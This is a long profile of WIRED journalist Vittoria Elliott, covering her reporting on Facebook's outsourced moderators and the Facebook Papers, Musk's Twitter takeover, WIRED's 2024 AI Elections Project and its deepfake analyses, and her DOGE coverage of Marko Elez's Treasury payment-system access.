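# Vittoria Elliott: reporting on technology platforms, politics and power

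## Development work, freelance reporting and Rest of World, to 2022

Vittoria Elliott covers "platforms and power" for the American technology magazine WIRED. Platforms are online services, such as Facebook or X, that carry what their users post and set the rules for it. The people who own and run them have power that extends well beyond their own websites. By February 2025, Elliott was covering technology owners who had also gained a say in running the US government. She told the radio program *On the Media* that WIRED's reporters had spent years listening to what these people thought about government and regulation, and so had some idea of what was coming. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2025) quoted her remark from the program that "Now they are in a position to make the world run that way."

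She came to the subject through international development. *Wired hires Elliott to cover platforms and power* (Roush, 2022), published on a trade site about business journalism, described her career when WIRED hired her. She earned a bachelor's degree in international relations and psychology at Tufts University in Massachusetts, where she was also an international relations research scholar, and she graduated from Columbia University's journalism school in New York. Her background was in development, policy and entrepreneurship, and she had worked in Ghana, Kenya and India. As a freelancer she wrote about technology's effects on societies, with a focus on policy, disinformation, labor, human rights and conflict. A later biography, Concordia's *Vittoria Elliott* (2024), adds that she has worked with ProPublica, an American nonprofit investigative newsroom, The New Humanitarian, which covers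 humanitarian crises, and the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Both sources are short notices of the kind that journalists often supply themselves, so they are good evidence of where she worked and what she worked on, but not of the quality of her work.

### Rest of World

Before WIRED, Elliott was a staff writer at Rest of World, an online publication about technology outside the West. Sophie Schmidt founded it as a nonprofit in 2020, according to SPD's *The Rest of the Story*. Its name is a catchall term that companies use for people and markets outside the wealthy Western countries. In its own description in Idealist's *Rest of World*, the publication says its staff like the term because it captures the "casual disregard for billions of people" that they are working against.

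*Why Rest of World covers tech news globally* (Roush, 2021) excerpts a piece in which Anup Kaphle, then the executive editor, described the aim more cheerfully. Kaphle mentioned a grocery app in Turkey that was taking on the old practice of delivering food by passing wicker baskets through windows, and a black-market platform for illegal drugs in Ukraine. Kaphle wrote that such stories show people inventing things without waiting for permission from Silicon Valley. Elliott's subjects were less cheerful. Concordia lists them as disinformation and labor in markets outside the US and Western Europe, and her best documented stories from the period are about one American company, Facebook, and its obligations to people far from its headquarters.

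### The moderators

Disinformation is false information spread with intent to deceive, while misinformation also covers honest mistakes. Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, limits or leaves up. People and software both do this work. It connects the two subjects on Elliott's beat, disinformation and labor, because people have to view lies and violent footage as part of their job to keep them off a platform.

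The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found in a report on the industry that the major social media companies outsource the vast majority of their content moderation. Without moderators, the center noted, users would face a flood of spam, bullying, neo-Nazi screeds, beheadings and child sexual abuse, yet the companies keep the people who do this work at the margins. The center linked that neglect to harm abroad. Facebook had expanded into distant markets in search of new users without enough moderators who understood the local languages and cultures, and the companies gave too little attention to people misusing their platforms to stoke ethnic and religious violence in places from Myanmar to Ethiopia. If the center is right, companies often harm both moderators and users by treating moderation as an expense to keep out of sight.

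Elliott reported on this workforce with Tekendra Parmar in a Rest of World feature called "Invisible labor: The trauma of Facebook's outsourced graphic content moderator workforce." The one honor that her biographies mention was almost certainly for this feature. Roush wrote in 2022 that her work at Rest of World had earned a nomination for a One World Media award, but did not say which story. One World Media is a British organization that gives prizes for coverage of the global south, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its *Longlist 2021* (2021) includes "Invisible labor," under both reporters' names, among ten entries for the Print Award, which is for feature articles of 750 words or more. The other entries came from outlets including CNN, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *Nature*. *Longlist 2022* (2022) has nothing by Elliott among that year's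 new entries, so the 2021 listing is the only candidate.

Roush's word "nominated" is slightly less clear. One World Media uses "nominees" for the final three in each category, which it planned to announce a month after the longlist. Roush may have meant that the feature reached the final three, or only that it was among the ten on the longlist. Even a place on the longlist is a fair distinction, since the organization had received more than 500 entries from 96 countries across 15 categories.

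The subject was already in the news when the feature appeared. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States for trauma they had suffered on the job. The World's *Moderator*, a news page from that month, noted that the settlement covered only US workers and raised the question of Facebook's contractors elsewhere, who are the kind of people Rest of World exists to cover.

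Some of them have since gone to court. In Kenya, 185 former Facebook moderators sued over poor working conditions and unlawful dismissal. They accused the contractor, Sama, of doing little to make sure they got professional counseling after what they had seen. Out-of-court settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, which the moderators' lawyer blamed on Facebook's insincerity. Kenyan judges have allowed the case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, to go ahead, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*, though that ruling does not decide whether the moderators will win.

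Content moderation has not become much easier work. *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025), a first-person article from the London-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism, puts the number of moderators worldwide in the tens of thousands and calls them "exhausted, traumatised and underpaid." The reporter had listened to moderators describe videos of murder and mutilation, and found the descriptions alone hard to forget.

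### Facebook outside the West

Another Rest of World story under Elliott's byline described how a seven-hour outage of Facebook's services affected seven users around the world. One, in Nigeria, called it "painful." *A Dependency on Facebook in Developing Nations is the Company's Strategy*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes the story's main argument. Elliott wrote that for hundreds of millions of people, Facebook's products are also storefronts and sources of health and emergency help, and that in some regions Facebook simply is the internet. She thought this was largely by design, because the company wanted exponential growth and had prioritized bringing people in the global south online through its own products.

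Seven users are too few to measure the dependence they illustrate. Pixel Envy also qualifies the phrase "by design", noting that people in many of these places already relied on WhatsApp for their trade before Facebook bought the messaging service. Facebook then made people more dependent on it through Basics, a package of online services that included Facebook and received preferential treatment from local internet providers.

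This kind of dependence makes it more important how much a company spends on keeping its service safe in each country. The evidence on that spending came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked a large collection of the company's internal documents to journalists. *The Wall Street Journal* had them first, followed by a consortium of 18 news organizations, and the documents became known as the Facebook Papers. Haugen explained the leak by saying, "I think the Global South is in danger."

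That quotation opens *The Facebook Papers reveal staggering failures in the Global South*, which Elliott, Nilesh Christopher, Andrew Deck and Leo Schwartz published in Rest of World on October 27, 2021. Over 72 hours, the team went through more than 60 articles by *The New York Times*, CNN, *The Washington Post* and the rest of the consortium, and organized the findings by country. They concluded that Facebook "chronically underinvests in non-Western countries," and that this had left millions of users exposed to disinformation, hate speech and violent content and had helped spur hate, violence and even armed conflict.

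Rest of World's digest of 60 articles depended on the quality of those articles, and Elliott and her colleagues had little to work with where the consortium's reporters had not looked. *The saviour complex of Facebook’s critics*, a commentary from Digital Planet, a research program at Tufts, criticized the consortium for including Fox Business and *Le Monde* but no outlet from the global south, though Haugen had named the global south as the reason for the leak. It suggested that *The Indian Express* might have been better placed to understand what Muslims in India were going through. The Rest of World story could not correct this, since it drew on the same coverage, but it could put the material about each country in one place.

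Other accounts of the documents support much of the claim about underinvestment but also complicate it. Facebook had sorted countries into tiers of priority. Amnesty International's *The Facebook Papers* (2021), citing the technology news site The Verge, lists Brazil, India and the United States in the top tier, "tier zero"; Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy in tier one; 22 more countries in tier two; and all others in tier three. Brazil and India ranked above every country in Europe, so the tiers did not simply divide the West from the rest. But a high rank did not guarantee safety, as Amnesty found that hate speech and disinformation on Facebook's platforms had had devastating results in places including India.

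But Platformer's *The tier list*, from a newsletter about technology companies, describes countries lower down with no local fact-checkers and no "war room," the kind of team that Facebook assembled to watch for trouble around an election. Some also lacked classifiers, the software that flags posts likely to break a rule. Facebook had no classifier for misinformation in Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia. The danger there was known, since all three had been in the highest risk category the year before, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a classifier has to learn each language from examples, which takes time, so a missing one doesn't prove that somebody refused to pay for it. Amnesty went further than Elliott and her colleagues did in the opening of their story, and argued that in some instances Facebook's inaction looked like a deliberate choice to protect its business model.

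Platformer acknowledges that spending more in bigger markets would hardly be controversial for a regular company, but argues that Facebook is not a regular company in countries where it effectively replaces the internet. Elliott's story about the outage matters here because the argument depends on whether people can easily go elsewhere. A thinly staffed Facebook is just a poor product if they can, but it is much harder to say that safety should depend on what a market is worth when the company has worked to become the way that country gets online.

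The weakest part of the case is the claim that underinvestment contributed to violence. Internal documents can show that Facebook lacked a tool and that its staff knew it, but it's hard to tell from them how much violence would have happened anyway in countries with long conflicts of their own. "Helped spur" is reasonable, and probably about the strongest claim the evidence supports.

Few people who had followed the issue were surprised. Elliott and her colleagues presented the documents as confirmation of what activists, journalists and civil society groups in the global south had alleged for years. A follow-up by Rest of World's staff in November 2021 found the same lack of surprise. Pixel Envy's *Much of the World Looked at the Facebook Papers and Shrugged* quotes the passage in which Rosemary Ajayi, a lead researcher at the Digital Africa Research Lab, said that hardly any of the coverage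 was news to her. She still found the papers "vindicating," because people in developing countries had spent years reporting systemic failures to the platforms, "only to be gaslit."

Vindication did not lead to much. José Luis Peñarredonda, a Colombian journalist, had asked on Twitter whether the papers contained anything about Latin America, and got no reply. He told Rest of World that, as far as he knew, no government authority in the region had reacted either. In Africa, civil society figures worried that governments would use the papers as an excuse to restrict what people could say online. Ajayi also doubted that a campaign such as #DeleteFacebook would ever catch on across the continent. By the following May, when Roush reported the move, Elliott had joined WIRED, where her beat also included the platforms' conduct at home.

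## Twitter, platform rules and AI in elections: WIRED, 2022 to 2024

Roush reported Elliott's move to WIRED on May 1, 2022. On October 27, Elon Musk, who already ran Tesla and SpaceX, bought Twitter, one of the platforms on her beat, for $44 billion. He later renamed it X. Elliott says covering the purchase was basically all she did from that autumn into 2023.

She described the work in the February 2025 radio interview, On the Media's *How Wired Magazine is Scooping the Competition. Plus, Whither the Democrats?* She did not name the people she had spoken to, some of whom Musk had fired from Twitter's trust and safety staff, the employees who write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse. Others had to convince Musk to keep some of their programs going so that the company would comply with other countries' laws during elections there.

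Yoel Roth had the kind of job she was describing, though nothing indicates that he was one of her sources. He led a trust and safety organization of 220 people and quit two weeks after Musk arrived. In an interview published by Poynter (2023), Roth said he had spent much of those two weeks trying to work out whether Musk was his boss. Musk had fired several top executives the day after the purchase and had told employees to turn off the company directory. Roth was more worried about Brazil's upcoming presidential runoff than about the US midterm elections. President Jair Bolsonaro had used social media to attack Brazil's electoral courts. In their first conversation, Musk readily said that he did not want Twitter to cause violence there, which surprised Roth.

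Musk was open to the argument, at least at first. But a platform run this way keeps its safeguards only as long as its owner cares about them, and most of the people who could have reminded him were soon gone. By June 2023, Roth believed that only one of his core team still worked at Twitter, and he called its trust and safety program "nonexistent." Roth had fallen out badly with Musk and is not a neutral witness, but others describe cuts on a similar scale. Michigan Public (2024), introducing a book by the *New York Times* reporters Kate Conger and Ryan Mac about the takeover, put the loss at about 75% of all staff and noted that Musk had dropped rules against hate speech and disinformation. According to Public Notice's *Yoel Roth on Elon Musk gutting Twitter's election integrity team*, Musk also fired half of the team that worked on elections, after the company had promised to expand it.

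Problems continued in Brazil, where Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Musk had fired nearly all the staff responsible for content moderation and public policy. It thought X's failure to enforce its own policies was part of the reason a Supreme Court justice, Alexandre de Moraes, had issued orders to the company. It also criticized de Moraes for suspending some accounts indefinitely when he could have had individual posts removed. Elliott's sources had worked on how a platform with a new owner and few local staff complies with another country's law.

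Elliott thinks the Twitter story taught her how to report on Musk. She told On the Media that political reporters go to parties and build relationships with the people they cover, but that the technology industry had been unfriendly to this approach since it began to attract more criticism after 2016. WIRED's reporters had learned to report from inside companies instead. She also learned how Musk treats an organization he has just taken over, which proved useful when he turned to the US government. She was explaining her own team's success two years later and named no particular stories, so her account is better evidence of whom she talked to than of how accurate each story was.

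### The AI Elections Project

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about a month after Musk bought Twitter. The chatbot made generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, familiar to the public. Platforms were cutting the staff who dealt with false information just as it became much easier to make. Many people worried especially about deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered media that show people saying or doing things they didn't. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk.

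More than 60 countries were holding elections in 2024, and Elliott (2024), in *How AI is Impacting Elections Around the World*, promised that WIRED would track "every instance of AI's use in and around those campaigns" throughout the year. This became the WIRED AI Elections Project. It covered any known use of AI to make political content, honest or not, so it could include a candidate's translated speech as well as a forged recording.

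Elliott is the only reporter clearly credited with the project. RealClearInvestigations, a site that links to investigative stories, listed it under her name alone on May 30, 2024, and Nieman Lab's *Wired is tracking generative AI use in the 2024 elections* (2024) covered it on June 3 without naming any reporter. Others may have gathered some of the cases. Nilesh Christopher, her co-author on the Facebook Papers story, is a plausible contributor. *Christopher to cover AI for LA Times* (Roush, 2025) lists WIRED among the outlets he freelanced for, and One Young World's *Nilesh Christopher* credits him with showing how Indian parties used synthetic voices and AI avatars to reach voters in 2024. Neither source connects him to the project by name, and no independent account describes a role in it for Will Knight, who writes about AI for WIRED.

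Other organizations ran similar projects. Rest of World, Elliott's former employer, had launched a tracker on April 16, its staff told GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. Most of the tracker's early entries came from Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which had already voted. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images* mapped major deepfakes around elections from September 2023 onward.

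### What the cases were

The fullest public analysis of WIRED's collection is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there. Both thought the alarm about AI was misplaced. They sorted all 78 cases in the project by intent, counting a case as deceptive if, for example, somebody had used AI to show a candidate saying something the candidate never said. They did not count parody, unintentional chatbot errors or a campaign's open use of AI to improve its own material as deceptive.

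Half of the cases, 39 of 78, involved no intent to deceive. Campaigning was the most common use among these. Of 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters campaigned with AI, 19 seemed meant to improve the material rather than to mislead. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages at meet-and-greets and had a clone of his voice read them aloud, with voters' knowledge. In Venezuela, journalists had AI avatars present news that the government disliked, so that it could not retaliate against them personally. A local news organization in Arizona made deepfakes to teach its audience how easy they are to make.

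Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most of the AI use was not deceptive, and later corrected this to half, or 39 of 78 cases. Without four financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians, it is a slight majority, 39 of 74. They also found that WIRED's project had marked a video as AI-generated although it featured a hired stage actor. This is the only known error in the 78 cases, but it shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI made something.

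For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor. It never came to more than a few hundred dollars. The best-known American deepfake of the year was a robocall in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A street magician from New Orleans made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes," made with ordinary editing or none, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win.

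Kapoor and Narayanan had made the underlying argument before the elections. The hard part of an influence campaign is getting a falsehood in front of people who will believe it, and generative AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce but not to distribute. The people most likely to believe a falsehood already agree with its message. A crude edit is enough for them, and there is probably enough false material around to satisfy them already. People on the other side are unlikely to believe even an excellent fake, so additional falsehoods compete for the same small audience. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the remedies lie in repairing institutions and trust, and that focusing on AI offers false comfort by making the problem look like one with a technical fix.

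I find the argument about distribution more convincing than the one about cost. A few hundred dollars is a small expense for a presidential campaign, but it is several hundred times the price of the fake Biden recording, and the difference would matter to someone who wanted a recording for each of a thousand local races.

The reply that nobody would hear most of those recordings is strong, but it depends on distribution, not on what each fake costs.

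Sorting cases by their maker's intent has a drawback too, because a deepfake made with harmless intent can still mislead people once others share it. Chow (2024), in *AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections*, interviewed Christina Walker, who helped build a database of more than 500 political deepfakes at Purdue University. Her team also found that most were satire, education or commentary. But Walker said that one person may post a deepfake with a clear label, and "Twenty retweets later, someone else is sharing it as if it's real." Some of WIRED's 39 cases with harmless intent may therefore have done harm.

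### Effects on voters

In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make a broader case against alarm, based on political scientists' finding that persuasion usually fails. They cite a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only a minimal effect. Voters' loyalties often go back to early life, and voters tend to be too skeptical of true news rather than too trusting of false news. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars can barely sway voters, a homemade deepfake probably can't either.

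This is good evidence about ordinary persuasion in democracies, which is all Simon and Altay mean to cover. It applies less well to fakes that give false practical information, such as a robocall about when or whether to vote, because they can work without changing anyone's opinion. An average effect near zero also doesn't rule out a small effect in a very close race. In *Apocalypse later?*, one expert told Jackson and Conroy (2024) that "a stadium full of people" would decide the US election.

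In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, New York University researchers Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) had already objected to confident claims on either side. They agreed that the worst predictions had not come true, but thought it was just as rash to declare that "political misinformation is not an AI problem," a line from the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. They had tried to build a comprehensive archive and ended up with 71 examples. They asked political consultants to send in their work, but very few did. They also searched Meta's and Google's advertising archives by hand for a small gray line reading "digitally created," because the companies left that label out of the data researchers can download and filter. They counted WIRED among the teams that had tried the same thing with similar results.

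The size of each collection seems to depend heavily on how its makers searched. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from an international panel of scientists, drew on 215 incidents across 50 countries, nearly three times WIRED's total. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in a note that the low number in WIRED's project could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that the project had missed many. DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative* points out that campaigns often have little reason to admit to using AI. Researchers cannot see private WhatsApp messages, and platforms have also made public posts harder to study. Chow notes that Twitter ended free access to the interface researchers had used to collect its data, a change under Musk that made it harder to measure the AI use Elliott was trying to count.

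A collection like WIRED's can establish that people used AI in a certain way in a certain country, and it can correct an impression based only on the most frightening examples, but it can't show how common each use was. Journalists notice a deepfake of a president more readily than a speechwriter's use of a chatbot, which would make AI use look more deceptive than it is. Deceptions that nobody detects are left out, which would have the opposite effect. The figure of half therefore applies only to the cases that came to light.

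Effects on voters are harder to measure. *The AI Election Panic*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that up to 20,000 people received the fake Biden call. Finding out how many stayed home because of it would require comparing them with similar voters who never got it. The same article reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. That makes large effects less likely, since an election that AI had plainly overturned would have been hard to miss, but small effects could have gone undetected.

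A list of AI-made media also leaves out the damage done when people falsely call real media fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that his opponent, Kamala Harris, had used AI to invent the crowd at one of her rallies. Jackson and Conroy point out that thousands of people were there. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a public figure gains when a real recording can pass for a fake, even if no one has used AI.

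### Since 2024

These findings describe the software and campaigns of 2024, and even some people who thought AI's effects were modest expected more in later elections. By April 2026, the headline of The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) described far more activity than WIRED had cataloged. Most state laws on deepfakes in election season require political actors to disclose their use of AI but do not limit it. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told The American Prospect that the technology moves so fast that legislators will be "addressing yesterday's problems." More deepfakes would not by themselves refute Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued that supply was never the constraint. But they would make it more important to measure who sees deepfakes and what those people do next, and disclosure helps with that only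 if researchers can search the disclosures.

Confusion about what is real has also continued. In November 2025 Modi, by then in his third term as India's prime minister, called for restrictions on the use of AI in deepfakes. In 2023 he had complained about a supposed deepfake of himself performing a traditional dance. Waghre (2026) recalls in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* that the video was real and the dancer was a man known for looking like Modi.

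## Identifying the staff of DOGE: WIRED, 2025 and 2026

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. According to *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit arm of Congress, the order renamed an existing technology office the US DOGE Service and called for a DOGE team in every executive agency. DOGE's official job was to modernize federal software, and agency heads had to give it full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and computer systems. Elon Musk, who led the effort at first, had the much bigger goal of cutting federal spending. In WBUR's *DOGE didn't save taxpayers $1 trillion, after all* (2026), the *New York Times* reporter David Fahrenthold recalled that Musk had talked of cutting $2 trillion from a federal budget of about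 $7 trillion, and later $1 trillion.

DOGE did not tell the public who worked for it. Elliott told On the Media that even federal employees sometimes knew the newcomers only by their first names, and that some newcomers used non-government email addresses.

### The engineers

On February 2, 2025, WIRED published "The Young, Inexperienced Engineers Aiding Elon Musk's Government Takeover," which identified six engineers aged 19 to 24. Elliott was the sole author, according to the credits in *No Fanboys Need Apply*, a *Columbia Journalism Review* podcast (Greenwell, 2026). She told On the Media that the engineers were former interns or employees of Musk's companies, and that many were also connected to Peter Thiel, chairman of the data analytics company Palantir. She said they seemed to be DOGE's "foot soldiers," the people who went into government systems, but were not necessarily typical of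 its staff.

The headline stressed their inexperience, and Fahrenthold's reporting on the Department of Veterans Affairs gives some reason to think it mattered. He told WBUR that a DOGE staffer there had searched the department's contracts for suspicious terms, such as "consulting," and listed hundreds to cancel. The department's leaders approved the list but stopped the cancellations about four hours later because it included contracts for cancer research and clean linen. The staffer had already founded a couple of startups, so the problem was ignorance of government more than youth.

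WIRED broke several DOGE stories that week, not all of them by Elliott. She credited colleagues with the report that one young staffer had a background with hacking groups. On the Media credited WIRED, without naming reporters, with revealing that DOGE had gained access to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau data and was building a chatbot for the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's business operations.

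### Marko Elez and the payment system

Two days after the engineers story, WIRED reported that Marko Elez, a 25-year-old linked to Musk who worked for DOGE at the Treasury, had direct access to the government's payment system. On the Media's host called Elliott the first to identify him, but she shared the byline with Dhruv Mehrotra, Leah Feiger and Tim Marchman. Feiger and Marchman also oversaw the magazine's DOGE coverage as editors, according to Greenwell.

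Elez's access mattered because the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service pays most of the government's bills. In fiscal year 2025 it made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth more than $6 trillion, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). A person with "read-only" access to a payment system can look at its data, while a person with "read/write" access can also change it, for example by altering the amount of a payment. Changing the source code alters how the system itself works, and an administrator may also be able to decide what other users can do.

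WIRED reported that Elez had read/write privileges on two of the Treasury's most sensitive systems, could change their code and had many administrator-level privileges. This summary comes from the cybersecurity journalist Kim Zetter's analysis for Zero Day, *Court Documents Shed New Light on DOGE Access and Activity at Treasury*. WIRED did not say whether he had changed anything, but Josh Marshall of the news site Talking Points Memo reported the same day that Elez had altered the code of the live payment system.

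At a White House briefing, a Fox News reporter asked whether DOGE's engineers had read-only access. The spokeswoman said yes and added that they were not allowed to write new code. "Our sources indicate that is not true," Elliott told On the Media. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said in interviews that the team was "on read only" and could "make no changes." A letter to him published by the Senate Banking Committee later quoted those statements.

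A week after WIRED's story, a career technology executive at the bureau defended its handling of the matter in court and gave the first detailed official account. Gioeli (2025), in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli*, swore that the bureau had given Elez a monitored laptop and copies of the source code for three systems. Elez could edit the copies in a sealed-off "sandbox" but could not put his edits into the live systems. His access to the payment data was supposed to be read-only, but the bureau had mistakenly given him read/write access to one database, the Secure Payment System, through which agencies submit and certify their payments. Gioeli wrote that Elez had logged in to it once, during a supervised demonstration on February 5, and that staff found the error the next morning. There was no sign that Elez had changed anything or even knew that he could.

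So an official had conceded under oath that "read-only" did not fully describe the access. But the affidavit also complicated WIRED's account. Zero Day suggested that the reporters or their sources might have confused the power to edit a database, or a copy of some code, with control over the network. It also pointed out that WIRED had reported the write access on February 4, a day before Gioeli said Elez got it. Marshall acknowledged in Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Treasury Update* that the filings put "a different gloss" on what both he and WIRED had reported.

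Later reviews largely settle the question. GAO used the system's logs to date the write access to January 31 and its correction to February 1, and the Treasury Office of Inspector General gave the same dates. Both found that Elez first logged in to the database on February 5, so by their account he was never logged in while he could change data. GAO does not name Elez, but Government Executive (2026) pointed out that GAO's details about "employee B," including his resignation date, match the public reporting on Elez.

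*Day Seven of the Trump Musk Treasury Payments Crisis of 2025* (2025), published in the public finance newsletter Notes on the Crises, gave a fourth version. An unnamed source said officials had explicitly granted read/write access on a Saturday, closed the request, and reopened it the following Wednesday to make the access read-only. The source thought press coverage had probably forced the change.

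| Account | Write access began | Write access ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gioeli | February 5 | February 6 |
| Notes on the Crises, from one unnamed source | February 1 | February 5 |
| GAO and Treasury Office of Inspector General | January 31 | February 1 |

GAO's dates deserve the most trust, since Gioeli was writing within days of the discovery, before the forensic work was finished. But GAO also found that the request for Elez's access had gone back and forth between "read-only" and "read/write," and that the last entry before approval was "read/write," which fits the unnamed source's story. Treasury officials told GAO that this had confused the administrator who set up the account. Anyone who saw that request in early February would have had good reason to tell a reporter that Elez had write access, even if someone had already corrected the account.

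WIRED was therefore right about the central fact, which Bessent's assurances left out. For a short time, Elez's account could change data in a sensitive payment system. The official evidence doesn't support the rest of its report. It shows write access to one system, not two, and an ability to edit code only in copies. None of the reviews describes the sweeping administrator's powers that WIRED reported. If GAO's dates are right, the write access had ended three days before the story appeared, and the White House spokeswoman's answer about read-only access was accurate on the day she gave it. GAO called its findings on access preliminary, and Elez had not answered its questions.

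The reviews also found problems unrelated to write access. On January 30 Elez, without approval, emailed two DOGE staffers at the GSA a file listing payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency, to more than 350 people. He password-protected the file, but GAO found that he put the password in the same email. The bureau's chief privacy officer considered the information low-risk because it lacked Social Security numbers and birth dates, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Staffer Broke Treasury Rules Transmitting Personal Data* reported that the bureau discovered the email only after Elez had left, in a forensic review that also found he had made no changes to payment data.

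Elez had never completed the required security training or signed the bureau's rules for users. GAO judged that the bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls it examined. His supervisor, Thomas Krause, could ask staff to show him any payment system while he watched over their shoulders, and the bureau cannot produce a full list of what he saw. The inspector general was milder, calling the bureau's controls generally adequate and the write access "human error." In a July 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) said the inspector general had corroborated GAO, which is fair for the events but omits this difference in judgment.

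The stories had consequences before anyone had settled the details. Nineteen state attorneys general sued on February 7, and a judge temporarily blocked DOGE's access to the payment systems the next day. Two weeks later the court issued a longer-lasting injunction. State of New York's *Plaintiff States’ Sur-Reply Addressing Defendants’ Declarations* (2025) quotes the court as calling the way the Treasury brought in the DOGE team "chaotic and haphazard." The court objected mainly to the process, though, and did not rule that such access could never be lawful. It partly lifted the ban in April, and the modified injunction was still in effect in late November, according to *State of New York v. Trump* (Karira, Price and Canady, 2025).

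### Whether to name them

Elez resigned on February 6, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about racist posts on a social media account linked to him. The next day, Musk announced that he would rehire him. By then Musk was also using X to threaten people who had "doxxed" DOGE's staff, in the words of On the Media's host. Doxxing usually means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can harass them. The host did not think WIRED had done this, but said readers had used its reporting to track down the engineers and tried to share their addresses and phone numbers.

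Elliott acknowledged to On the Media that she had been criticized for naming the engineers. She said that journalists can't necessarily control what people do with published information, and that it was wrong to use the names to find the homes of the engineers' families. She thought members of Congress should instead ask about the engineers and worried citizens should call their legislators, which nobody could do without knowing who the engineers were. She added that if the engineers had turned out not to have substantial power, "our calculus might have been different."

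Her critics could fairly reply that the harassment was foreseeable. A 19-year-old who follows orders is also less responsible for a policy than Musk or a cabinet secretary, and WIRED could have described the engineers' ages, employers and access without naming them. GAO described Elez's conduct thoroughly while calling him "employee B."

But GAO could demand records from the Treasury. Reporters could not, so they relied on names to find out who people were. The *Journal* could connect Elez to his posts only because it knew his name, and his posts bore on whether he should have held the job. Elez also fits Elliott's test of substantial power well. GAO found that the Treasury had classed his position as one whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security, and had given him an interim clearance the day after he started, before finishing his background investigation. That evidence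 covers only Elez, however. The case for naming each of the six engineers in the earlier story depends on what that person could do. Elliott said in the interview that they had administrator access, but WIRED's reporting about Elez went too far on that same point.

### The later stories

"Inside Elon Musk's 'Digital Coup'" recounted DOGE's first six weeks, from its arrival at the government's personnel office to its move into the Social Security Administration. The byline has nine names: Makena Kelly, David Gilbert, Elliott, Kate Knibbs, Mehrotra, Dell Cameron, Marchman, Feiger and Zoë Schiffer. According to the Online News Association's *Inside Elon Musk's 'Digital Coup'* (2025), the team spoke with more than 150 federal workers, policy experts and Musk enthusiasts. With so many reporters, it is impossible to tell which parts were Elliott's.

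Later in 2025 she interviewed Sahil Lavingia, a former DOGE staffer at the Department of Veterans Affairs. She said on WBUR that Lavingia had told her DOGE was a convenient scapegoat for unpopular parts of Trump's agenda, especially the mass cuts to the federal workforce. As a former DOGE employee, Lavingia had an interest in saying so, but Elliott pointed out that the goal of shrinking the government predated Musk's involvement. It appeared in Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's return to office, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had openly supported it.

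"DOGE Isn't Dead. Here's What Its Operatives Are Doing Now," which WBUR credited to Elliott in January 2026, argued that many of Musk's recruits were still in government even though he was no longer in the headlines. Some had moved to an office for redesigning federal websites under Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb. One of them appeared not to be an American citizen, and foreigners rarely get to work on sensitive government systems. He had posted photographs from work on social media, at least one of which seemed to show a whiteboard in the background. He had also worked at the underground mine in Pennsylvania where the government processes retirement claims, the subject of a separate WIRED story that Elliott credited to a colleague, Caroline Haskins.

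### "Efficient for whom?"

DOGE also set out to link government databases. Elliott told WBUR that this work was continuing, and Fahrenthold thought it could be DOGE's most important legacy. Elliott gave the example of SAVE, which immigration officials use to check people's legal status. The government has combined it with information from Social Security and the tax authorities, apparently to help with immigration enforcement and find noncitizens on the voter rolls.

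Her first objection concerns consent. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, she said, an agency that collects personal data for one purpose must publish a notice before using it for another, so people who file their taxes should not later find the information used in an immigration case. Her second objection concerns mistakes. Agencies update their records at different times, and people move, marry, change their names or become citizens. Elliott shares her name with an academic and regularly gets tagged in the other woman's papers. That mix-up is harmless, but a similar one in a government database could make someone lose their Social Security benefits. In a country of more than 300 million people, she said, "errors at that scale can ruin people's lives."

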